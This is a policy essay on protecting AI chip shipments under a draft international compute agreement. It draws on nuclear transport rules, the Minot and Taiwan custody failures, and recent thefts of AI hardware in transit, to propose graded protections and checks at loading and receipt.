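Approval would need to be much faster for chip transfers. The United States and Japan could spend two years on one plan because the voyages were rare, while chip transfers under the draft agreement could come with only 14 days' notice. It would probably be more practical to agree on a few standard plans in advance and have inspectors check that each journey follows one of them. But the lightly guarded freighter Milhollin described met the international standard of its day, so the inspection body should also be able to stop an unsafe journey even if it follows the rules.

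Japan hid the *Akatsuki Maru*'s route from the public while sharing the ship's location with the United States. Inspectors would not need to make a chip convoy's route public either. The convoy could report its position to a foreign government without revealing it to thieves.

Chips carry no radiological hazard, so coastal states would have much less reason to object to their passage. Chips could also go by air, since a crash would destroy the servers without contaminating anything. A flight would take hours instead of the weeks needed by sea, and could avoid landing in third countries.

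Naval cannon would be of limited use for protecting chips. They make sense for nuclear cargo because a thief at sea would have to seize the whole ship or unload heavy casks. But a few dockworkers with a trolley could remove a server before the ship sailed. Even for a sea crossing, much of the security would therefore depend on who watched the loading and unloading, each in a port under some government's control.

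## What international rules for nuclear transport require

Japan shipped its plutonium home under the protection of naval guns, but international law requires much less. The main treaty on guarding nuclear material, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, opened for signature in 1980 and sets a few short requirements for shipments. The IAEA publishes far more detailed advice, which states are free to ignore. Governments could borrow from both in writing rules for AI chips, though both were designed with thieves and terrorists in mind rather than cheating governments.

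### Which rules bind states

| Document | Version | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention | 1980, amended in 2005 | Yes, if they have joined. The amendment binds only states that have ratified it |
| INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations | Revision 5, 2011 | No, unless another agreement or law requires it |
| Nuclear Security Series 26-G, the IAEA's transport guide | 2015 | No |

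The original Convention came into force in February 1987, according to the IAEA, and its protection rules covered civilian nuclear material on international journeys. Each state must protect such material on its territory, and on its ships and aircraft, at the levels set out in an annex. It may export the material only with assurances that it will be protected at those levels for the whole journey. It needs the same assurances to import from countries outside the treaty, so members can impose the rules on non-members that want to trade with them.

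The 2005 amendment, which took effect in 2016, extended the treaty to nuclear facilities and to material that never leaves the country. States must now pass laws on physical protection, appoint a regulator and guard against theft and sabotage. But the annex still applies only to international journeys and to domestic ones that pass through international waters or airspace. For other domestic journeys, states must follow 12 general principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Most consolidation of chips would probably take place within countries, so a chip agreement that copied this structure would apply its weakest rules to most journeys.

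INFCIRC/225 provides much of the detail. It is not binding in itself, but some bilateral agreements make it binding for nuclear material supplied under them, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, an Australian government paper. WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport, lists a proposal for a sixth revision among drafts from August 2024.

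The most useful document for planning a convoy is the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Material in Transport* (26-G, 2015), which explains how to put the recommendations into practice. The IAEA's newer *Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material in Transport* (2024) adds technical detail.

National law can also make international rules binding on companies. *Appendix E to Part 73* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules reproduces the treaty's transport levels word for word. Governments could do the same with an annex on chip transport if they wrote it as precisely as a regulation.

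### Protection by type and quantity

The rules follow a "graded approach", in which protection increases with the danger of the material. They sort loads into three categories by how useful they would be to someone making a bomb. The thresholds below are for fresh material, which has not been in a reactor. Highly enriched uranium is uranium with at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and the weights refer only to that isotope.

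| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more |
| II | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg |
| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |

Anything below Category III needs only "prudent management practice", by which the IAEA means the care a commercial carrier would normally take of goods of that value.

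A lorry may carry several materials, so the guide gives formulas for adding them up. In one, the regulator divides each amount by its Category I threshold and adds the results. A load with 1 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of uranium-235 scores 0.5 plus 0.8, or 1.3. Any load that scores 1 or more is Category I, so this one is in the top category even though neither material would be on its own. H100-equivalents likewise give a single total for a load of different chips.

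### What the top category requires

The binding rules for a Category I journey are nearly the same as those in the US–Japan treaty. They require advance arrangements for transferring responsibility, constant surveillance by escorts, and close communication with forces that could help. Neither text requires the escorts to be armed or sets a minimum number of escorts.

The IAEA guide recommends much more:

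- **Guards.** Trained guards should accompany every shipment, including during loading and unloading. The guide encourages states to arm them where the law allows. For road journeys, at least one separate guard vehicle should accompany each vehicle carrying material, and someone with security duties should ride beside each driver.
- **Communications.** A protected control centre should track the shipment and keep in secure voice contact with the convoy and the response forces. It should have backup channels that use different technology, so that one fault or jammer can't cut off everyone.
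- **Route planning.** The shipper or carrier should write a security plan covering the main and alternative routes, stops, safe places to shelter and the people authorised to take delivery. The national regulator should approve it, then authorise the particular journey after checking the latest threat information.
- **Secrecy.** As few people as possible should know the route and schedule in advance, and someone should vet them first. The plan can be in parts, so that each organisation sees only what it needs.

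The guide also suggests having two people in every convoy vehicle so that each can notice and respond if the other does something unauthorised. This costs little and would suit a chip convoy, though it fails if both people take orders from someone who wants the cargo diverted. The secrecy rules are harder to copy because the draft chip agreement requires 14 days' notice to inspectors.

Guards and barriers can partly substitute for each other. If the law limits the number of guards or their weapons, the guide recommends a vehicle that takes longer to break into, so that help can arrive in time. A chip convoy could also rely on a stronger vehicle in place of some guards, but only on routes where the police would come quickly and would not side with the attackers.

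A regulator can set these rules by listing the measures every carrier must take, or by describing the threat and letting each carrier design its own defences. The second method is more flexible, but the regulator has to share sensitive intelligence with the carrier and then judge whether the design is good enough. For chips, a list would probably work better at first, because foreign inspectors could check whether a lorry had two crew members and a working tracker without seeing either government's threat assessment.

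### Who is responsible at the border

A state remains responsible for its shipment until it properly transfers that responsibility to another state. The IAEA guide explains where this happens:

- **By land**, responsibility passes at the border.
- **By air**, it normally passes where crews load or unload the cargo, depending on what the governments have agreed. The aircraft's flag does not settle the matter.
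- **By sea**, the governments have to define the point themselves. If the ship passes through a third country's territorial waters, they must also settle who protects it there.

The guide recommends a written agreement between governments for every international Category I shipment. This is especially important when the shipment has armed guards, because a haulage company is unlikely to get permission for foreign guards to carry weapons. The sending state should also tell any transit states in advance and get their cooperation.

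Suppose a lorry carrying 80 servers reaches a border. The first country's guards have to turn back because they can't take their weapons across, and the second country's guards are an hour late. The second country becomes responsible for the servers once the lorry crosses, so there is no gap in responsibility on paper, but the servers are unguarded for an hour. To help prevent this, the receiver is asked under the guide to confirm that it is ready before the shipment leaves.

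A poor handover can also make a loss impossible to trace. If 80 servers leave and 79 arrive, each country can claim that the other lost the missing one, unless both checked the load at the border. The guide recommends checking locks and seals before departure and whenever the cargo moves between vehicles or forms of transport. It warns that most seals show only that someone may have opened a container, and only when somebody inspects them. Counting all 80 servers would be more reliable but would mean opening the trailer at a stop where thieves might be waiting. Checking the seal and opening the trailer only if something looks wrong seems a reasonable compromise.

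Most chip journeys would not cross a border, but the chips would still change hands. A university might hand its servers to a haulier, which might store them overnight before delivering them to a data centre. WNTI (2014) notes that nuclear shipments also involve guards, police and emergency services, often from several countries, and that each organisation needs clearly defined responsibilities. An observer who stayed with the servers throughout the journey could report what happened at each handover, even if every other person in the convoy changed.

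### What the rules leave to each government

Under the Convention, responsibility for protecting nuclear material within a state "rests entirely with that State". No international body supplies the guards, approves the routes or checks every shipment. A national regulator does this, and although it should be independent of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, it is still part of the government. The IAEA can give advice and pass on news of a theft. Its inspectors also check nuclear material under separate agreements, as they did in Libya, but they don't police its transport.

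The Convention also excludes military material, whether it is carried by America's Office of Secure Transportation or a Russian warhead train. If a chip agreement had the same exclusion, a government could exempt a cluster by transferring it to the defence ministry.

The treaty is even less help when the government itself is the thief. States must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, or to move it across a border "without lawful authority", but a government that ordered such a move would presumably have authorised it. If the government staged a robbery instead, it would have to inform other states that appeared to it to be concerned. It would not have to provide information about the criminal proceedings if the suspect and the material had both stayed in the country, and it could withhold anything that would jeopardise its security. It might therefore be able to meet its obligations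 by sending a short notice and disclosing nothing more.

Another state could take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless either side had opted out of those procedures when it joined. The case would probably take years, and in that time someone could use the missing chips for several training runs.

These omissions make sense for the treaty's original purpose. Governments generally want to keep plutonium from terrorists, so each has its own reasons to guard it well, and few would accept foreign guards on their roads. The draft agreement on chips is already more intrusive, because it would require an international body to approve each transfer.

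### A scale for chip loads

A graded approach would also save money on chip transport, since three servers do not need the same protection as a full trailer. The illustrative scale below starts just above the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The times for reaching the draft's limit on training runs are the best-case estimates used earlier. Each level includes the protections of the lower levels.

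| Level | Load, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the training limit | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 16, up to 100 | Four months to two years | Locked and sealed vehicle, tracking, counts at both ends |
| 2 | More than 100, less than 500 | Three weeks to four months | Approved security plan, second crew member, response force on call |
| 1 | 500 or more | About three weeks or less | Separate guard vehicle, control centre, inspectors travelling with the convoy |

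The 100-unit threshold comes from the draft's size bands, and 500 is a round number that puts a full trailer of 640 H100s in the top level. A GB200 NVL72 rack would be in Level 2 if each of its 72 chips counted as two H100s. Level 1 could also serve as the missing definition of a "major" transfer.

Splitting the load is the obvious way around the scale. Two trailers with 320 chips each would be in Level 2. Seven vans with at most 12 servers each would be in Level 3, and 40 vans with two servers each would fall below the scale. Technicians could then reassemble the servers into a 640-chip cluster at the destination.

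Nuclear material has the same problem, because the categories apply to the total in a single vehicle. Five vans with 400 grams of plutonium each are all in Category III, although together they hold enough for Category I. Under the IAEA guide, shippers planning a series of small shipments should not compromise security for convenience. They should consider the current threat, the total amount in transit and whether the authorities could respond to several attacks at once. But the guide has no fixed rule for adding up the loads.

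A chip agreement could require inspectors to add up everything an owner sends out within 30 days. Under that rule, 40 vans carrying 16 chips each in the same month would count as a 640-chip load. To stay at or below 16 chips in every 30-day period, the owner would have to send one van every 30 days, which would take more than three years. Inspectors would need to count by owner rather than by building, or a company could avoid the limit by spreading its shipments over several sites.

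Splitting a load can be sensible protection against thieves, since whoever robs one van gets 16 chips instead of 640. It does less to stop a government, which could divert many small loads and recombine them later. So it might be reasonable to base the number of guards on the size of each load, but to decide whether inspectors are present based on the total being moved.

The thresholds for AI chips would also need regular updates. The two-kilogram threshold for plutonium was already in the US–Japan treaty of 1987 and has lasted because the physics of a bomb does not change. But AI developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a load of chips that seemed harmless when governments set the thresholds might not be a few years later.

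## What investigations of lost nuclear custody found

Escort rules don't help much if the people moving the cargo are wrong about what it is. The US military made this mistake twice in just over a year. In August 2006 it sent parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries. In August 2007 it flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana on a bomber whose crew thought the missiles were unarmed. Nobody stole anything in either case, but the official inquiries described in unusual detail how routine checks failed.

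### Minot to Barksdale, August 2007

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Technicians at Minot replaced the nuclear warheads with inert payloads, and B-52 bombers then carried the missiles south on two pylons, six on each. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by independent advisers to the Pentagon, is the main public reconstruction of the 30 August flight.

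Before the flight, munitions staff replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day. Those documents still listed the original two pylons, one of which still carried its warheads.

The storage building held armed and inert missiles together. The only way to tell them apart was to look through a small window in each missile, according to *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's university. Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off.

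| Who | What the procedure required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the store | Check every weapon in the building before other work starts | Did not check properly and missed the warheads |
| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles | Check the payloads, then connect the trailer | Connected the trailer while the first check was still going on |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Check the payloads before accepting them | Accepted them without checking |
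| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Inspected only the pylon with inert missiles |

Even on the inert pylon, according to Spencer and colleagues, the officer responsible looked at just one missile.

The bomber flew more than 1,400 miles and then stood unguarded on the tarmac at Barksdale for nine hours. When the base's convoy crew came to collect the missiles, they followed their checklist, looked through the windows and saw the warheads. The Board credits the whole crew and doesn't identify who noticed first.

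By then, nobody had known where the warheads were, or noticed they were missing, for more than 36 hours. Senator Carl Levin gave this figure in *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the incident. An Air Force general testified that the weapons had been secure and always in the hands of airmen. No outsider seems to have touched them, but people don't guard a missile as a nuclear weapon if they think it is inert. Levin pointed out that in an emergency the pilots could have unknowingly jettisoned the warheads.

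The inquiries differ on whether the crew chief broke a rule. The Board found that the same checklist applied to these missiles whatever they carried. Spencer and colleagues write that the crew chief had no duty to check them, because the flight was meant to be non-nuclear. If they are right, the rule had a serious flaw, because a crew that wrongly believed its cargo was harmless would not have to check it.

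### Missile parts sent to Taiwan

The Taiwan error took much longer to discover. The four items were nose-cone assemblies for the Minuteman III, an intercontinental missile. They contained fuses that control when a warhead explodes, according to the Arms Control Association, but no nuclear material. The Secretary of Defense asked Admiral Kirkland Donald, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, to investigate. Officials blacked out much of the public version of his report, so the account of the early steps below comes mainly from Spencer and colleagues.

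In February 2005, an automatic stock-levelling system ordered ten of the assemblies for F.E. Warren, an Air Force base in Wyoming. Staff there received them correctly and put them in secure storage. Four days later, a manager three months into the job decided that Warren had too many and told the base to send four to a warehouse at Hill Air Force Base in Utah.

Warren's shippers put the paperwork inside the containers but did not mark the stock number on the outside. Staff at Hill should have opened the containers, compared the contents with the paperwork and returned a signed receipt. They did none of this, and the containers went into an unclassified warehouse. Nobody at Warren followed up on the missing receipt. Some time later, warehouse staff scanned a barcode to identify the containers' contents. When the scan failed, they chose a stock number that belonged to a helicopter battery,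 labelled the unopened containers with it and put them on a shelf.

After that, the warehouse's records would have looked normal. They listed batteries, and a worker who counted the boxes would have found the right number. In June 2006 the warehouse received an order for four batteries for Taiwan, and on 1 August it began shipping the missile parts instead. According to Donald (2008), *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan*, three containers arrived on 25 October and the fourth on 9 November.

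The Taiwanese noticed the mistake, and a written discrepancy report reached the Defense Logistics Agency, which ran the warehouse, in January 2007. The US Army office in charge of the sale did not follow up until June. The logistics agency authorised disposal of the items without first identifying them. American officials recovered them on 21 March 2008, three years after they left Warren. They had been under Taiwanese military control for about 17 months.

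If Taiwan had thrown the parts away, the United States might never have learned that they were missing. Donald found that the Air Force's records of manufacture, use and disposal were incomplete, so it could not say exactly how many of these assemblies it should have. Counting the stock therefore could not show what was missing.

His team found another assembly in unclassified storage, under the stock number of a different battery. It had reached Hill about a year after the four that went to Taiwan. Elsewhere, staff had reused containers without removing the old labels, and at least one container marked "EMPTY" held a component.

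### How routine wore down the checks

The checks at Minot had weakened over several years. To save time, crews had begun connecting the trailer during the first inspection of the store, which should have taken about 45 minutes. Staff had once marked inert missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. Some crews told the Defense Science Board that they did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

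The Air Force had also dropped a stronger safeguard for bomber weapons, under which each crew checked the weapons' serial numbers and signed a formal document when it took custody. It dropped the practice because these weapons moved only within a base for exercises, but kept it for the warheads of intercontinental missiles, which regularly leave their bases. That reason no longer applied once bombers began ferrying missiles to Louisiana. A ban on storing armed and inert missiles together had also lapsed, and Spencer and colleagues found no record of when.

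Each shortcut probably seemed harmless. If the missiles have been inert on every previous trip, a careless crew gets the same result as one that carefully looks through 12 windows, and finishes sooner. Nobody learns that the check matters until a missile isn't inert.

Inspectors from outside the base should have noticed, but they sometimes watched the preparation of only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's inquiry, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

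Rough arithmetic shows why the four checks at Minot gave so little protection. If each crew missed one error in 100 and worked independently, all four would miss the same error only once in 100 million times. But every crew started out believing the missiles were inert, and each could assume that an earlier crew had checked. If this led each crew to skip the check half the time, all four would miss the error one time in 16. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. Adding a fifth crew with the same belief would have reduced the chance of a miss only to one in 32.

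### Causes, dismissals and reforms

The Air Force told the Senate that discipline had broken down among a small group of airmen at the two bases. The Defense Science Board and Donald instead blamed a long decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. Senator John Warner said the two explanations seemed "at odds with each other".

The evidence supports the broader explanation. The Board found the same confusion about procedures when it talked to other crews, and Donald found similar faults in labelling and storage at several bases. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. In 1990 generals led the main offices and commands that worked chiefly on nuclear forces, but by 2007 colonels or mid-level civil servants held most of those jobs.

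Donald put much of the blame on divided responsibility. Four commands disagreed about which was in charge of maintaining the intercontinental missiles. Auditors had been reporting since 2002 that depot staff failed to open and inspect containers, but managers had never dealt with the underlying problem. Two of the units responsible for maintaining the missiles had received no report on the Minot flight until Donald's team asked what they had learned from it.

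A task force under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, then examined the whole system. Its first report described how the Air Force had given nuclear work a lower priority as it focused on conventional wars, according to the Arms Control Association. Its second found a "distressing degree of inattention" among senior officials across the Defense Department, though Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reported that the task force assessed the Navy favourably.

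Some of these conclusions suited people who wanted more support for nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* notes that the Secretary of Defense had also asked the task force to promote understanding of the American deterrent, and argues that the task force shifted from fixing problems to advocacy. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the root causes relies on inference and expert opinion. The inquiries are therefore more reliable on which crews skipped which checks than on whether a loss of prestige caused those lapses.

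By February 2008 the Air Force had removed seven leaders, including a wing commander, and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. In June, after Donald submitted his report, the Secretary of Defense announced the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head and its top general (Miles, 2008, *Top Air Force Leaders Resign Following Nuclear Component Mishandling*). The Air Force later took action against 15 officers, six of them generals (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force takes action against officers for Donald Report Deficiencies*).

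In October 2008 the Air Force also announced a new Global Strike Command to control all its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents. The Defense Science Board had recommended more practical changes, including separate storage for nuclear weapons and a return to serial-number checks and signatures at every change of custody.

It is less clear whether the reforms worked. The first three inquiries into the Minot flight made 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had completed nearly a quarter of them by February 2008. In January 2009 the director of Schlesinger's task force called the Air Force "immensely responsive", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Three years later, Spencer and colleagues described much of the reform as "movement without direction or focus", although Air Force headquarters had paid for their study. They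 also found that most officers in essential nuclear jobs had not read the investigation reports.

Both judgements came from talking to officials rather than testing crews, so they do not establish whether missile handlers now look through every window on a routine move. Surprise tests would be better evidence.

### What accident reports leave out

An accident inquiry works backwards from a known failure, which is a good way to find weak checks but a poor way to measure how often they fail. Nobody counted the flights on which crews skipped the same checks and arrived safely because the missiles really were inert, so there could have been two such flights or 50.

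The error rate for the warehouse at Hill was unreliable. The contractor that ran the warehouse claimed one mistake with a classified shipment in every 180,000 transactions, based on the discrepancy reports that other sites sent in. Air Force auditors had found in 2005 that bases failed to send 61 percent of the reports they should have sent. If the same share was missing from the contractor's figure, the rate would be about one in 70,000. Even that rate leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the Taiwan shipment went unnoticed for about five months.

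The inquiries are also weak evidence about theft. Nobody at Minot was trying to hide the warheads, and one look would have revealed them. A thief would pick the shipments that people check least and use a label that scanned properly. Taiwan complained when it received the wrong goods, but a thief's accomplice would have signed for them and kept quiet. The cases show where a system is weak, but a thief who knew those weaknesses would probably get past its checks far more often than accidental errors do.

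### Identifying chips at loading and receipt

Better guards would not have prevented either error, because the B-52's load and the containers sent to Taiwan both arrived intact. Even if an armed escort had travelled with the containers all the way from Utah and kept every seal unbroken, Taiwan would still have received missile parts.

The same could happen with AI chips. A convoy could deliver 80 sealed crates to a monitored data centre without an unplanned stop, and the 80 server cases inside could contain no working chips. Someone therefore has to identify the chips before the crew seals the load and again on arrival. Inspectors who checked only on arrival would discover that chips were missing but not whether they had ever been on the lorry, while a check only at loading could miss a swap on the road. In both American cases, the recipients caught the mistake, but only after the cargo had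 travelled a long way under the wrong description.

A signed list of serial numbers at each handover would be a sensible minimum. The receiving team should probably read the numbers itself, without seeing the list from loading, and send them to the inspection body, which would compare the two. A tired inspector who had the loading list could tick it off without reading the numbers, much as each crew at Minot relied on the one before.

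Inspectors should also check loads that supposedly contain no chips. The Minot crews relaxed because they thought the missiles were inert, and inspectors might relax in the same way about crates marked "empty" or "scrap". The draft agreement counts broken chips as working ones until someone certifies their destruction. This rule would help if inspectors applied it at the loading dock.

A serial number on the outside of a server is weak evidence of what is inside, so inspectors would need to open some of the cases. If eight of the 80 servers in a trailer were dummies, opening 20 at random would give about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one were a dummy, the chance would be 25 percent. Running calculations on every server at the destination would take longer but would catch more dummies, since a dummy could not complete them.

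To keep these checks from becoming lax, the inspection body could sometimes plant an error, such as a wrong serial number on the loading list, and see whether anyone reported it. Inspectors would then have a reason to keep looking after hundreds of correct loads. The tests would also show how often inspectors miss errors, which accident reports can't. If inspectors caught 97 of 100 planted errors, their miss rate for errors of that kind would be roughly 3 percent.

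Reports of a mismatch would need a short deadline too. The written report from Taiwan went unresolved for about 14 months. By the earlier best-case estimate, the 640 chips from one trailer could complete more than 20 training runs at the draft agreement's limit in that time. The inspection body would have to start looking for missing chips within hours, even if most mismatches turned out to be typing errors.

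## Thefts of electronics and AI hardware in transit

The nuclear transport record contains many mistakes but very few thieves, so ordinary freight provides better evidence about theft. Criminals in the United States steal lorry loads of servers, memory and networking equipment on their way to data centres, and in 2026 they apparently took two loads that had security escorts. A chip convoy would carry much the same cargo, so these cases are easier to apply to it than cases involving plutonium voyages. However, they offer little evidence about a government that wants to divert chips.

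### What the loss figures measure

The most quoted figures come from CargoNet, a network owned by the data company Verisk through which companies and police share reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) reports 677 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. The table also includes earlier quarters, the annual total from Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026), and the latest quarter as reported in Land Line's *Cargo thieves are getting better returns while putting in less work*.

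| Period | Incidents | Losses as first estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 884 | $128 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 772 | $112 million |
| All of 2025 | 3,594 | $725 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | 767 | $132 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 677 | $305 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 547 | $230 million |

The dollar totals are partly estimates because CargoNet uses an average value when a report gives no value for the load, according to Claims Journal's *Report Shows Cargo Theft up 13% in 2Q* (2025). The total should therefore equal the average value multiplied by the number of thefts. The 2025 figures fit this almost exactly, since 2,646 confirmed thefts at an average of $273,990 come to $725 million.

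This method exaggerates the effect of a few huge losses. Suppose a quarter has 540 thefts and half of them have a reported value. One theft of $30 million would raise the average by about $111,000. Applied to all 540 thefts, that increase would add $60 million to the total, twice the amount stolen. Verisk warns that a few multimillion-dollar losses pushed the second-quarter average up to $564,009.

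Verisk also revises its estimates. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) put losses for the first quarter of 2026 at $131.58 million. In June, a Verisk notice gave only "more than $121 million" for the first five months, perhaps because it left out thefts with no reported value. Just before the 4 July holiday, Verisk estimated more than $359 million for the first six months. The first estimates for the three quarters of 2026 add up to $666 million, but Land Line gives $718.9 million for the year so far. Comparing the latest quarter with the $111.88 million in Verisk's *Cargo theft holds steady in Q3* (2025) would therefore probably overstate the growth.

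A count of large thefts is more reliable because it doesn't depend on averages. Land Line reports 19 thefts with documented values of $1 million or more in the third quarter of 2026, up from nine a year earlier. The numbers are small, and rising hardware prices would push some loads past $1 million, but the increase suggests that thieves are choosing more valuable cargo.

Many victims never report a theft. Experts quoted in Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft* say companies fear damage to their reputation or higher insurance premiums. Overdrive's *California cargo theft horror stories* cites a California task force's estimate that about 75 percent of cargo theft goes unreported. The owner of a $10 million load would find it harder to leave a theft unreported, if only because of the insurance claim, but the public might not hear about the theft for months.

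Recorded incidents could therefore have fallen partly because fewer were reported. Scott Cornell, who chairs the American branch of a cargo-security association, cautioned in FreightWaves' *CargoNet reports $304.6M in losses* that one quarter's drop was not yet a trend. The number of recorded incidents fell again in the third quarter.

None of these figures gives a loss rate, because nobody publishes the number of loads that travelled safely. They also mix AI hardware with copper, food and trainers. Finance.ua's *В США похитили оборудование для ИИ и дата-центров* reports that the cargo-security company Overhaul puts losses of AI-hardware cargo in 2026 at more than $150 million. Overhaul and Verisk both sell products that protect against theft, so they have some interest in making the problem look serious.

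### Stealing a load with false papers

Many thieves trick a warehouse into loading the goods for them instead of stopping a lorry. On 30 April 2026 the FBI published an advisory about criminals who break into the computer accounts of hauliers and freight brokers, the firms that match loads with lorries. The criminals pose as the company whose account they have taken over, arrange to carry a genuine load, and redirect it. According to NTD's *FBI Warns of Surge in Cargo Theft as Hackers Reroute Deliveries*, this has been going on since at least 2024.

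The person who collects the load may be an accomplice with a false identity or an honest driver who doesn't know the job is fraudulent. The thieves can then send the owner a fake photograph of a broken-down lorry to explain why the load is late. CargoNet calls this scheme a fictitious pickup. It recorded 158 in the second quarter of 2026, down from 165 a year earlier, while the incidents it classifies simply as theft fell from 488 to 378. Fraud has apparently declined less than break-ins to parked trailers.

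Six pallets of Nvidia hardware worth $11.4 million left Oakland for Texas on 29 August in a lorry passed off as a food transport company's. Investigators lost track of the load in San Bernardino County, in Southern California, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*. Oakland police received a report on 13 September, 15 days after the load left. Judging by the price of a current eight-chip server, about $550,000, the pallets could have held some 20 servers, or 160 chips. That would be ten times as many chips as the draft agreement allows outside declared facilities, even if each counted as only one H100.

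Fewer details are public about larger losses. Thieves took $38 million of equipment in a single incident in Reno, Nevada, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products disappeared in the same city in July 2025. The Washington Post's *How cargo thieves are stealing millions of dollars in tech hardware* describes a $31 million load of 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules whose tracking signal vanished about an hour from El Paso.

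Warehouse staff can also steal cargo before it goes on the road. At São Paulo's main airport, two pallets of Nvidia graphics cards disappeared the day after clearing customs. Brazilian police suspect two forklift operators and the employee who checked and released goods, who was supposed to be a safeguard against theft by the other two.

The advice from the FBI (2026) is mostly about knowing who has the load. It tells companies to confirm unexpected messages through a second channel and to keep photographs of drivers, licences, number plates and vehicles. For a chip convoy, the loading team could get the same details from the escort organisation beforehand and refuse to load any lorry that didn't match.

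### The crashes in California

Two reports in the summer of 2026 described thieves who deliberately crashed into escort vehicles. WIRED's account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026), relies mainly on Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now advises on freight security. NBC News also interviewed Pachuca, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. Truck News' *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments* covers an earlier alert from Overhaul about one such theft.

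| | WIRED | NBC News | Overhaul's alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads | Two | Two | One |
| Route | Both from Silicon Valley to Southern California | One to Fayetteville, Georgia; one from California to Texas | In the Bay Area |
| Cargo | Data-centre equipment worth millions | Server equipment worth $13 million; rack components worth about $10 million | AI hardware |
| What happened to the escort | One rear-ended, one spun off course | A vehicle struck each | Rear-ended |
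| Escort crew | Private security in unmarked cars | Included off-duty police in the Georgia case | Not given |

WIRED and NBC probably describe the same two thefts, since both rely on Pachuca and report a pair of recent cases with the same unusual method. Tom's Hardware places the $13 million theft around the Mojave Desert, which a lorry from Silicon Valley to Georgia could well cross, so WIRED may have described only the first part of each journey. Overhaul's case looks like the rear-ending in WIRED's account, because Danny Ramon of Overhaul told WIRED about it. Matching the cases is a judgement, since the accounts still give different routes and no police force has publicly linked them, but it is safer to count two thefts than four or five.

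Even those two thefts are not fully confirmed. WIRED asked five state and local law-enforcement agencies but could not confirm either one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. Pachuca and Ramon had both heard about the thefts from police. A third source, J.J. Coughlin of the Southwest Transportation Security Council, knew that an escort company had reported an attack. When Overhaul issued its alert, investigators had not confirmed that the crash and the theft were connected.

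If the accounts are right, each theft went roughly as follows. A haulier with a valid registration number collected the load, and an escort car followed the lorry out. Hours into at least one journey, another vehicle hit the escort and drove off. The escort had to stop, but the lorry kept going and never arrived. The technology site TechSpot reported in August that neither the drivers nor the equipment had been found.

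Pachuca, Coughlin and Ramon all think the drivers may have been involved, and the events are hard to explain otherwise. In Overhaul's case, the escort crew repeatedly tried and failed to contact the lorry, and the driver then disappeared. An honest driver might have missed the crash or had orders to keep moving, but that would not explain the disappearance. Pachuca also said both thefts used recently sold motor carrier numbers, which are federal registration numbers for hauliers. An old number makes a new owner look like an established business. Someone could have threatened the drivers into taking part, though none of the accounts mentions this.

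### When the tracker is wrong

An app was tracking the Texas-bound load in NBC's account, but investigators found that someone had apparently faked its coordinates. According to Finance.ua, the monitoring system kept showing the planned route for a long time.

A tracker normally works out its position from satellite signals and sends it to a control room over the mobile network. Someone can falsify that position by sending imitation satellite signals to the tracker or invented coordinates to the control room. In both cases, control room staff see a lorry moving normally along the right road. The published accounts don't make clear which happened here.

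A false tracker signal is worse than a lost one, because losing the signal at least alerts the control room that something may be wrong. In Mexico in July 2025, officers lost the signal from a lorry carrying shoes and sports goods near Guadalajara and recovered the vehicle by searching the area, according to BSI, a company that advises on supply-chain risk. If the tracker had sent convincing false coordinates, they would have had no reason to search.

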